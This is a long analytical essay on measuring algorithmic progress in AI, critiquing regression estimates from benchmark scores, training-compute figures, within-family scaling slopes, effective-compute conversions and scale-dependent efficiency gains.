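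One possible reason for the jump is the change in training that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Their dividing line, November 2023, falls near the start of the middle period. If developers began training their models more on test-like questions around then, MMLU-Pro scores could have risen once and stayed up. This is a guess, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used other benchmarks in their experiments.

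The paper also reports the same regression on three smaller samples. The next table applies the formula for M to each. The yearly rates assume the same 19.5 months.

| Sample | Models | Compute slope | Latest period effect (standard error) | Multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
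| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 | 11 |

Among major developers' models, the estimated gain is about twofold, and the period effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among the larger half of these models, which matter most for forecasts and regulation, the estimated gain is 51-fold, more than twenty times the estimate for the full group.

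Much of the difference comes from the slope. The larger half's period effect of 0.799 would imply an eightfold gain with the slope of 0.885 from all 122 models, but it implies a 51-fold gain with the slope of 0.467. The low slope probably raises the period effect as well. If the newer large models also had more compute, the period effect includes any gain from that extra compute that the slope doesn't capture.

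Returns to compute might really diminish at large scale, at least on this benchmark. But splitting the models by compute also leaves each fit a narrower range from which to estimate a slope, and the high-compute half contains most of the models whose compute outsiders have to guess. Neither 2.2 nor 51 reliably measures progress at the frontier.

Even in the full sample, the slope has a standard error of 0.192, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 1.17. If the period effect stays at 0.692, the ends of that interval correspond to multipliers of 47 and 3.9. This range is rough because the estimates of the slope and the period effect would not vary independently, but the multiplier of 7.5 is clearly much too uncertain to justify two digits.

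In their own checks, Mertens and colleagues replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a curved trend in months, and found that the developer effects and the shares of variation explained hardly changed. These checks test how the fit divides performance among its causes more than they test the size of the multiplier.

They also let the slope differ between periods, to see whether newer recipes gain more from each increase in compute. The slope was 0.642 in the first period and 0.160 higher in the last, with a standard error of 0.193 on the difference. They conclude that the change is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.5. An increase of 0.5 would nearly double the original slope and make the efficiency gain much bigger for large models than for small ones. The data are therefore compatible with both a multiplier that is the same at every scale and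 one that depends heavily on scale.

### Compute at the frontier

The paper's best-known finding is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. To get this figure, Mertens and colleagues took the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and added up the components of each prediction. Compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

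A share of this kind depends on the chosen starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Comparing two models avoids this problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the difference between developers +0.3 and the model effect −1.3. The contribution from compute is therefore larger than the whole improvement, and the negative model effect offsets the excess.

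The −1.3 is the difference between the residuals of GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B. For GPT-4.5, the constant and compute terms give −21.10 + 0.789 × 27.6 ≈ 0.68. The terms for the latest period and for OpenAI add 0.69 and 0.81, so the predicted logit is 2.17. The actual score corresponds to a logit of 1.70, which leaves a residual of −0.47. Llama 2 70B had a residual of +0.85, so almost two-thirds of the −1.3 is due to how well the older model did for its compute.

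Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data don't capture the compute such models use while working through a problem. They report that including these models makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. The exclusion is defensible, since a fit to training compute alone can't account for that extra compute. But it removes the models in which a new technique made the most visible difference. The sample also ends in March 2025, before many more reasoning models appeared, so the 80–90% figure describes frontier models of an older type.

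### What wrong compute estimates do

The frontier result depends on the figure of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about eight times Epoch AI's largest estimate for any model as of September 2025. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as that estimate, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute of the best model grew about 600-fold over the period instead of nearly 5,000-fold. At the same slope, compute would then have contributed about +2.2, less than the full gain of +2.5. GPT-4.5's residual would change from −0.47 to about +0.24, so the model would look slightly more efficient than expected.

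Errors like this can also change the slope itself. Suppose that the errors are random, equally likely to be too high or too low. They spread the points out horizontally without changing their scores, which flattens the line:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + U)

V is the variance in log compute that remains after the fit has accounted for date and developer, and U is the variance of the errors. If the remaining log compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the slope comes out 8% too low. If the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude and estimates are typically off by a factor of three, the slope is little more than half its true value.

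The flattening exaggerates algorithmic progress, because the date term picks up the compute growth that the slope misses. In the invented cohorts, where efficiency triples each year, a slope 8% too low would give an estimate of 3.8-fold a year, and a slope about half the true value would give 35-fold. Samples of only large models are especially prone to this error because they have a narrow range of compute and many guessed values. The error may partly explain the 51-fold estimate.

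The effect of a systematic error in the compute estimates depends on which models it affects. If every estimate for one developer is too high by the same factor, that developer's intercept absorbs the error. The developer looks less efficient than it is, but the slope doesn't change. If only the largest models' estimates are too high, the slope does change. For example, a line through two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, has a slope of 0.69 if GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 FLOP and 0.92 if it used 5 × 10^26.

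A single point has far less influence in a sample of 809. Mertens and colleagues took parameter and data figures for 49 models from LifeArchitect.ai, then repeated the analysis without that site's estimates. Shared progress still contributes +0.7, and the rounded numbers imply a slope of about 0.8. The 7.5-fold gain for the full sample therefore doesn't depend on guesses about proprietary models.

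The frontier result changes more. DeepSeek-V3 replaces GPT-4.5 as the best model, with a score of 73.2% and an assumed compute of 10^25.8 FLOP. Compute now contributes +1.5, the developer effect −0.3 and the model effect −0.7. The paper's table gives the total as +2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but a rise from 30.2% to 73.2% is only +1.8 in log-odds, and the listed components add up to +1.2. With the correct total, compute would still account for most of the gain, but no longer all of it.

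The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 also looks wrong. It matches 6 × parameters × tokens, using all 671 billion of the model's parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token. Counting only those gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth of the assumed figure and only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At a slope of 0.79, this fourfold increase would account for about +0.5 of the +1.8, and better technique would have to account for the rest.

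## Can the effect of compute be measured with the recipe held fixed?

Some developers have better methods than others at any given time, but a time term treats all models released on the same date as equally efficient. The fit stays biased if developers with better methods also choose systematically different amounts of compute. Researchers can avoid this bias by estimating the compute slope only within model families, whose members share a recipe but differ in size. The within-family slope largely isolates the effect of compute. But few families include enough sizes to measure this slope, and the slopes found so far imply rates of algorithmic progress from about 4-fold to 20-fold a year.

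### Selection bias

In the fit that Ho and colleagues published in 2024, efficiency depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year. A developer can also test its methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use for the full model. If it does, those amounts depend on how good its methods are, which the fit doesn't measure.

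To find the direction of the resulting bias, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law. Suppose the model is so large, and the irreducible loss so small, that only the amount of data limits performance. Then

ln L = constant − β × (ln D + g × Y + ε)

Here L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, Y is the year, and g is the yearly growth rate of efficiency. β determines how fast the loss falls as D grows. ε is how far a model's log efficiency is from the trend for its year, and a fit on D and Y omits it.

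Let q be the average change in ε for each unit of ln D among models of the same date. (Formally, q is the covariance of ln D and ε, divided by the variance of ln D around its time trend.) In a large sample, the fit gives

fitted β = β × (1 + q)

fitted g − g = −(g + r) × q / (1 + q)

where r is the yearly growth rate of datasets. Whitfill's theorem states the sign of the second error. It assumes that datasets have grown over time, that more data helps, that efficiency has improved and that q is greater than −1. Under these conditions,

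sign(fitted g − g) = −sign(Cov(ln D, ε))

As in a pooled fit, the slope is too steep if developers with better methods also use more data. That leaves less improvement to attribute to the date, so algorithmic progress looks slower than it was. If they use less data, progress looks faster than it was. The same applies to model size.

Whitfill tested the size of the effect in a simulation, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. The simulated efficiency of data use grew at a continuous rate of 45% a year (a yearly factor of 1.57), and Whitfill varied the correlation between ε and ln D, running 1,000 simulations for each value. The fitted rate was 16.5% a year (a factor of 1.18) at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% (a factor of 2.53) at −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much efficiency is assumed to vary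 between developers.

### Do better methods go with more compute or less?

Whitfill gives reasons why better algorithms could go with either larger or smaller scale. The firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since a company that is good at handling data is probably good at training models too. But a developer with much better methods may be able to beat its rivals with a modest training run and have little reason to pay for a bigger one.

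The evidence is mixed. Mertens and colleagues find that every major developer in their data gets more performance from its compute than the developers of the smallest models do, which suggests a positive correlation. But when they regress developers' efficiency on relative model size, they find a negative relationship that is not statistically significant.

GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and, according to Ho and colleagues in the Rosetta Stone paper, performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. The same pattern holds within OpenAI, where GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. A separate intercept for each developer, as in Mertens and colleagues' fit, removes the bias from lasting differences between companies, but not the bias from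 a choice like this one, where the same company had a better method and therefore needed less compute.

### Did the 2024 estimate overstate progress ninefold?

Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed can't suffer from this kind of selection. Whitfill notes that such experiments give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly term divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would divide the estimate by about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two results could differ for many reasons besides selection. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, nevertheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

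Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap themselves and suspected that it came from the scale of their models. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Across much of this range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and of Hoffmann have similar slopes despite their very different exponents, so they are hard to tell apart with this data. Ho and colleagues also considered whether leaving out the irreducible loss had lowered their exponents, but gave this little weight because variants that included the irreducible loss produced very similar values.

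Whitfill's formulas give a reason to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. For selection alone to lower β from 0.37 to 0.04, q would have to be −0.89. This means that a model trained on ten times as much data as others of its date would, on average, use the data about eight times less efficiently.

Correcting β also changes the yearly term. With a steeper data slope, growing datasets explain more of the past improvement and better methods explain less. With the fitted yearly term of 0.036, the corrected g would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. Whitfill's two simulated results imply that datasets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. Selection strong enough to explain the whole gap would therefore mean that developers had become steadily worse at using data, which is hard to believe.

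A low exponent isn't strong evidence of selection, because Kaplan's experiments barely varied the recipe and still found a compute exponent of 0.048, close to the 0.05 that Ho and colleagues' fit implies. The theorem shows that the 2024 estimate could be badly wrong in either direction, but the figure of nine can't be used to correct it.

### Taking the slope from one recipe

Whitfill suggests two ways to avoid selection bias. Researchers could assign compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or look for events that changed a developer's compute without affecting the quality of its algorithms. Such events may be hard to find. A late delivery of chips, for example, would reduce the compute for the final training run but also delay the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

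Model families offer something close to an experiment. When a developer trains several sizes with the same data and procedure, ε is the same for all of them and can't be correlated with compute within the family. Ho and colleagues used this approach in the Rosetta Stone paper. They relate capability C to training compute F by a straight line,

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the within-family slope, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The logarithm is natural, so ten times the compute raises capability by 2.3 × k.

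Their first step was to estimate k separately in three families with four models each. The slopes were 0.18 for the original LLaMA models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. They then applied this average to other models, subtracting k × ln(F) from each model's capability to get its b. Among models that advanced the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

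exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

They left out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. A distilled model benefits from the compute that went into the larger model, but its own training total doesn't include that compute.

### How the choice of slope drives the answer

As in a time-indexed fit, a flatter slope makes efficiency gains look larger. For yearly growth, the relationship is

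yearly efficiency factor = exp(yearly capability gain / k) / yearly compute growth

In the next table, the calculated column uses the paper's estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 a year and Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth in compute. The last column gives the rates Ho and colleagues report from their actual data.

| Source of the slope | k | Calculated factor per year | Reported factor per year |
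|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Original LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 4 |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The simple calculation comes close to every reported rate, so nearly all the differences in the last column come from k. Replacing the Llama 2 slope with the Llama 3.1 slope lowers k by 40% and raises the estimate fivefold. At a slope of 0.34, the formula would imply no algorithmic progress.

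The pooled row shows the distortion described earlier in real data. Ho and colleagues fitted one slope to all the models with known compute and expected it to be too steep. It was about 30% steeper than the Llama average. In the invented pool of four yearly cohorts, the slope was 26% too steep.

Ho and colleagues also ran an ordinary regression on compute and release date and estimated an efficiency gain of about 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. Since b rose by 0.37 a year in that fit, its compute slope must have been about 0.12, which is flatter than the Llama average. If that average is right, the time term produced the kind of error that Whitfill describes, because models with less compute than others of their date tended to use better methods. This tendency would only need to be fairly mild, with a model that had ten times the compute of others of its date using it about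 1.8 times less efficiently. Random errors in the compute estimates would also flatten the slope, and if the Llama 3.1 slope is the right one, there is no error to explain.

Ho and colleagues report a range of 1-fold to 50-fold a year for their main estimate, from the bottom of the interval for Llama 2 to the top of the interval for Llama 3.1. This range is less cautious than it looks, because each interval accounts for uncertainty about how fast b rose but treats the family's slope as exact, even though the slope comes from only four models.

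When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40. The higher estimate describes the most efficient recipes known at each date, whether or not a developer had used them in its most capable model.

### Time horizons in two families

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) apply the same idea to time horizons, METR's measure of task length. In their theory, the log of the time horizon rises linearly with the log of training compute, with the same slope for every recipe. They tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

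They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave them 30 data points. They fitted a single slope, with a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left over after the intercepts, a measure they call the shared-slope R². A value of 100% would mean that the points for every combination fell exactly on a line with the same slope.

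The points level off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text. Adding parameters reduces only the part of the loss that comes from limited model size, and once that part is small, the fixed amount of data limits further improvement. The constants in Hoffmann's scaling law give a rough estimate of the effect, assuming 15 trillion training tokens. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters takes about 9 times the compute, but it lowers the loss as much as 17 times the compute would if a developer always divided it optimally between parameters and data. Going from 70 to 405 billion takes about 6 times the compute, but it lowers the loss only as much as about 5 times the compute would with optimal division.

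Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. The shared-slope R² rose to 94.9%. Some levelling-off remained, and a curve whose slope declines with compute fitted slightly better, with an R² of 97.2%. They regard the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive. If returns do decline at large scale, an average slope is too steep for frontier models and underestimates algorithmic progress.

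The within-family slope is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. In the forum post described earlier, the pooled fit gave a fivefold increase for the same increase in compute, which is a slope of 0.70. The pooled slope is about 54% steeper, which is between the 26% and 68% in the two invented examples. This comparison is rough because the forum post used unadjusted compute and a different set of models.

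Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress from the same relationship as in the Rosetta Stone comparison, but replace the capability gain with growth in the log of the time horizon. They get a continuous rate of 1.265 a year, or about 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. They note that this closely matches Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Like the Rosetta Stone result, though, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on the slope. If time horizons double every seven months, the long-run trend METR measured, using the pooled slope of 0.70 would reduce the estimate to about 1.4-fold a year.

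### How far can a slope be borrowed?

Holding the recipe fixed solves the selection problem only for the slope. The researchers then apply that slope to models with other recipes without measuring whether it holds there. The two studies use four model families in total, three from Meta and one from Alibaba. All are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train many of the frontier models, have not published the compute and scores of comparable families. Their within-family slopes could be steeper or flatter than Llama's.

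The slopes also differ among Meta's models. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1's slope is so low, and they trust it less than the other two. As far as they know, Meta did not distill the small Llama 3.1 models, but undisclosed distillation could lower the slope. If the small models in a family had learned from the largest one, they would score unusually well for their compute, so the slope would look too flat and the estimate of algorithmic progress would be too high.

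Training every model size on the same text doesn't explain the low slope either. It bends the line at the top, but by Hoffmann's constants, the full increase from 8 to 405 billion parameters is equivalent to a larger increase in compute than actually occurred, which should make the slope steeper.

Whitfill and colleagues treat Qwen 2.5 as a family with minimal distillation, while Ho and colleagues include it only in a version of their analysis that admits distilled models. In that version, the average slope is 0.1625 and the estimated gain is fivefold a year, so including Qwen 2.5 makes little difference to their result. It matters more to the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues because it is one of only two families they use. They advise caution about applying that estimate more widely.

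Errors in estimates of individual models' compute are also still a problem. At the average Llama slope, overestimating a model's compute eightfold lowers its b by 0.35, which is more than a year of progress. Using a fixed slope also means assuming that improvements don't help large models more than small ones, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test.

Post-training adds to both measured capability and training compute. Whitfill and colleagues see it as an advantage that their estimate includes gains from post-training, since time horizons and benchmark scores reflect them. But Epoch AI points out that too little public data exists on post-training compute to establish a trend. If developers used more compute for post-training than the estimates include, the effect of that extra compute appears in the fit as better efficiency.

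Epoch AI's review found that published estimates for pre-training, including their error ranges, run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess in that review, which includes post-training, is about 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That is higher than the central estimates from either within-family study. The evidence so far supports a gain of several-fold a year, but it doesn't favour 6-fold over 3-fold or 10-fold with any confidence.

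### Sixfold a year and the dominance of compute

An efficiency gain of sixfold a year seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. In the Rosetta Stone paper, frontier models gain 0.55 units of capability a year, and they would have gained about 0.3 units with no increase in compute. By that measure, algorithms contribute slightly more than half of the gain.

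Most of the disagreement is about how fast compute grew. The next table shows compute's share of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, over the 19.5 months between the midpoints of Mertens and colleagues' first and last periods. Its columns assume that efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year (implied by both Mertens and colleagues' main fit and Whitfill and colleagues), 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' main estimate) or 20-fold (Ho and colleagues' high estimate).

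| Growth of compute over 19.5 months | 3.5-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000-fold (Mertens and colleagues) | 81% | 75% | 64% |
| 600-fold (the same, with GPT-4.5 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 76% | 69% | 57% |
| 14-fold (fivefold a year) | 56% | 47% | 35% |

When compute increases 5,000-fold, it accounts for most of the growth even if efficiency improves 20-fold a year. When compute grows fivefold a year, compute and efficiency contribute about equally if efficiency improves 3.5-fold or 6-fold. The two findings are therefore compatible, but only the bottom row describes the growth of the largest training runs.

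The 5,000-fold increase starts from Llama 2 70B, which was not the best model of its time. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was trained with about 25 times as much compute. Much of the increase is therefore the difference between a mid-sized open model and the largest proprietary ones. If no training run before September 2025 exceeded 5 × 10^26 FLOP, compute grew at most 24-fold in the almost two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which is again about fivefold a year.

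The studies also count different things as algorithmic progress. Unlike Mertens and colleagues' 3.5-fold rate, Ho and colleagues' rate in the Rosetta Stone paper includes the advantages of individual developers and comes from data that include reasoning models such as GPT-5. Both differences make algorithms look more important in that paper.

Compute's share of progress depends on how fast compute and efficiency are growing. If compute only doubled each year while efficiency still improved sixfold, compute's share would fall to 28%, even though a tenfold increase in compute would add as much capability as before.

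But efficiency might not keep improving at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which also need compute. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons, because algorithmic progress slows too. When they add human researchers as a second input and keep the number of researchers growing as before, the growth of time horizons still falls by about 45%. If they are right, compute matters more than any of these shares suggest, because algorithmic progress also depends on it.

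## Does converting to effective compute repair the fit?

Estimates so far put algorithmic progress at several-fold a year. An analyst can use such a rate to convert every model's training compute into effective compute and then refit the line. This removes the distortion if the rate is correct and applies equally to models of every size. But a good fit after the conversion does not prove that the rate was correct, and experiments on small models suggest that the most important improvement of the past decade helped much more at large scale than at small scale.

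### The conversion

The analyst chooses a reference year and a yearly multiplier g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. Each model's training compute C then becomes

effective compute = C × g^(years since the reference year)

and the analyst refits capability against the log of this figure.

The effective compute of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025 depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. With 2023 as the reference year, it is the compute a 2023 recipe would have needed to match the model. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, roughly Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, that is 5 × 10^24 × 3^2 = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it improves sixfold a year, the central estimate in the Rosetta Stone paper, the figure is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of 4 after two years and would differ by a factor of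 16 after four.

The reference year does not affect the quality of the fit. Changing it multiplies every model's effective compute by the same factor, which moves the line sideways and leaves the slope and residuals unchanged. The choice of g does affect the fit, so the next table applies different values of g to the invented pool of four yearly cohorts, in which the true slope is 1 and efficiency triples each year.

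| Yearly multiplier g | Refitted slope | Average residual of the newest cohort | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no conversion) | 1.26 | +0.44 | 94% |
| 2 | 1.10 | +0.12 | 99% |
| 3 (true) | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.85 | −0.12 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.76 | −0.17 | 97% |

Converting to effective compute repairs the fit completely if the multiplier is correct. A multiplier that is too large overcorrects, so the slope comes out too low and the newest models fall below the line, which wrongly suggests that their developers got worse at training. Yet every converted fit in the table explains more of the variation than the unconverted one, so an improved fit is weak evidence for the chosen g. The invented data also contain no noise, and with the noise in real data, nobody could tell a fit that explains 99% of the variation from one that explains 100%.

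### Where the multiplier comes from

The obvious way to choose g is to pick the value at which newer models stop drifting off the line. But this is a time-indexed fit in another form. Writing t for the years since the reference year, the converted line is

capability = b × (log C + t × log g) + constant = b × log C + (b × log g) × t + constant

The right-hand side is a regression on compute and date, with b × log g as the yearly effect. The best-fitting g is therefore the one the time-indexed fit already implied, and it has all the same weaknesses. The drift disappears because the analyst chose g to remove it, so its disappearance is not a finding.

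Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make a related point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how AI systems might speed up AI research. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the gain in capability that compute doesn't explain. Economists similarly measure productivity growth as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. If efficiency is defined as the unexplained gain in capability, multiplying compute by efficiency will reproduce capability by definition.

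Taking g from a different study avoids circularity only if that study used different data. Applying the sixfold rate to the models in the Rosetta Stone paper would mostly reproduce what Ho and colleagues put in. Applying it to MMLU-Pro scores would be a fairer test, though a failure could mean that progress on that benchmark happened at a different rate.

A proper test needs models that weren't used to choose g. The analyst would fix g and the line using models released up to some date, then predict the scores of later models from their compute and release dates. Leaving out one model at a time, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024, is an easier test because other models of the same age stay in the fit.

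The next frontier model is a poor test of the conversion, because even the unconverted line can forecast it as long as both growth rates hold. New small models are much more informative. In the invented pool with one frontier model per year, a multiplier of six fits every point exactly, with a slope of 0.80. But for the year 4 recipe trained with year 1 compute, that fit predicts a capability of 1.86, while the model would reach only 1.43. The error is equivalent to 2.7 times the compute. Holding out the largest models of each year, as well as the newest models, would test whether a multiplier estimated on small models also holds for large ones.

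### One multiplier for every scale

The conversion gives every model from a given year the same multiplier, whether its developer used 10^19 FLOP or 10^26. On a plot of capability against log compute, better recipes would then shift the line left without tilting it. Anson Ho, in a review for Epoch AI, calls this picture oversimplified. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so his best guess of tenfold progress a year would make their recipes differ about a million-fold in efficiency. He finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms are.

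Distillation can give a large multiplier that clearly doesn't carry over to other scales. DistilBERT, a small language model, retained 97% of the larger BERT's capabilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute, which looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT learned from BERT. If nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distilling into a new 10^25 FLOP model doesn't produce the capability of a run thirty times as large.

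Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT studied the assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They call the efficiency multiplier the compute-equivalent gain and define it as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. A newer algorithm trained with compute C / f(C) performs as well as an older one trained with compute C. "Algorithm" here covers everything except the amount of compute, including the architecture and the balance between parameters and data. The usual single-number multiplier is the value of f at one particular C.

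Scaling laws show when this value will stay constant. Suppose that each algorithm's loss above the irreducible part falls as a power of compute with exponent α. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α_old / α_new)

If the exponents are the same, the power is zero and f is constant, so one multiplier is enough. If the newer algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain rises with compute, and a multiplier measured in small experiments will be too low for large models.

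### What the experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues began with the many small changes that developers have made to the Transformer since 2017. They took a model with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. A better rule for adjusting the parameters during training gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the step that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships) 1.17-fold. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

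They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of network commonly used for language before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching architecture, predicts that the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four of the changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold. The parts of a modern recipe probably work best together, so removing one loses more efficiency than adding it originally gained. A yearly multiplier calculated by multiplying the published gains of individual innovations will therefore tend to be too high.

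The ratios are rough. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the 7.9 became 5.9 and the 1.33 became 2.7. Either way, the combined gain at this scale is below tenfold. After adding other papers' estimates for three things they didn't test (mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens), they reach only about 76-fold, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend implies 22,000-fold over the same period.

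Both architectures were trained at a range of sizes to see whether scale could account for the difference. At a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible part, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At 2.5 above it, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. With these exponents, the formula for f implies that the gain from switching to the Transformer nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so later changes to the Transformer hardly affected the exponent.

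Developers also changed how they divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that most additional compute should go into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's, assuming Hoffmann's scaling law is correct. The formula gives a gain of 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46-fold at 10^25. These gains are theoretical, because it is unclear how closely developers ever followed Kaplan's advice.

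### Rebuilding the historical trend

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360-fold. It has three parts:

- switching from the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's advice: 352-fold
- rebalancing parameters and data: 3.7-fold
- everything else, including an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs: 2.6-fold

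The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total in log terms. A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in Ho and colleagues' estimate. The remaining 6.5-fold difference could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in the exponents.

MIT FutureTech, the group behind the project, announced an earlier version in which the two changes accounted for 91% of the gains. That version extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about fifteen times the compute in the later version. The percentages mean little without the scale, because the total gain depends on the compute at which it is evaluated.

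If the reconstruction is roughly right, much of the progress that a time term attributes to steady invention came from growth in compute. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and each increase widened the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, even in years without new discoveries. For a small model trained with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold over the same decade.

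### The same models, two rates of progress

When the gain from an algorithm depends on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same recipe but more compute each year. Their efficiency multiplier over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because each model is trained at a scale where LSTMs are further behind. Their multiplier over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, stays at twofold.

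The figure of zero depends on mixture-of-experts designs giving the same twofold gain at every scale, which is doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute, with one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. With either estimate, the models would show some progress against dense Transformers too. The rate would still differ from the one measured against LSTMs, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

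A reference year is therefore enough to define "effective compute" only if it stands for a particular recipe. The conversion also needs a multiplier that holds at the scale in question. The switch from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's shows how large the error can otherwise be. If an analyst uses the 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to convert a run of 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP that follows Hoffmann's advice, the result is 8 × 10^23 FLOP under Kaplan's. The full formula gives 10^25 FLOP, about thirteen times as much.

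Nobody can check the conversion when the reference recipe is much older than the model's own. Stating a current frontier model's effective compute in LSTM terms, for example, means estimating the compute for an LSTM training run that no one will ever carry out. If the older algorithm stops improving at some level of performance, no amount of compute will let it match the newer one above that level, and the multiplier is undefined.

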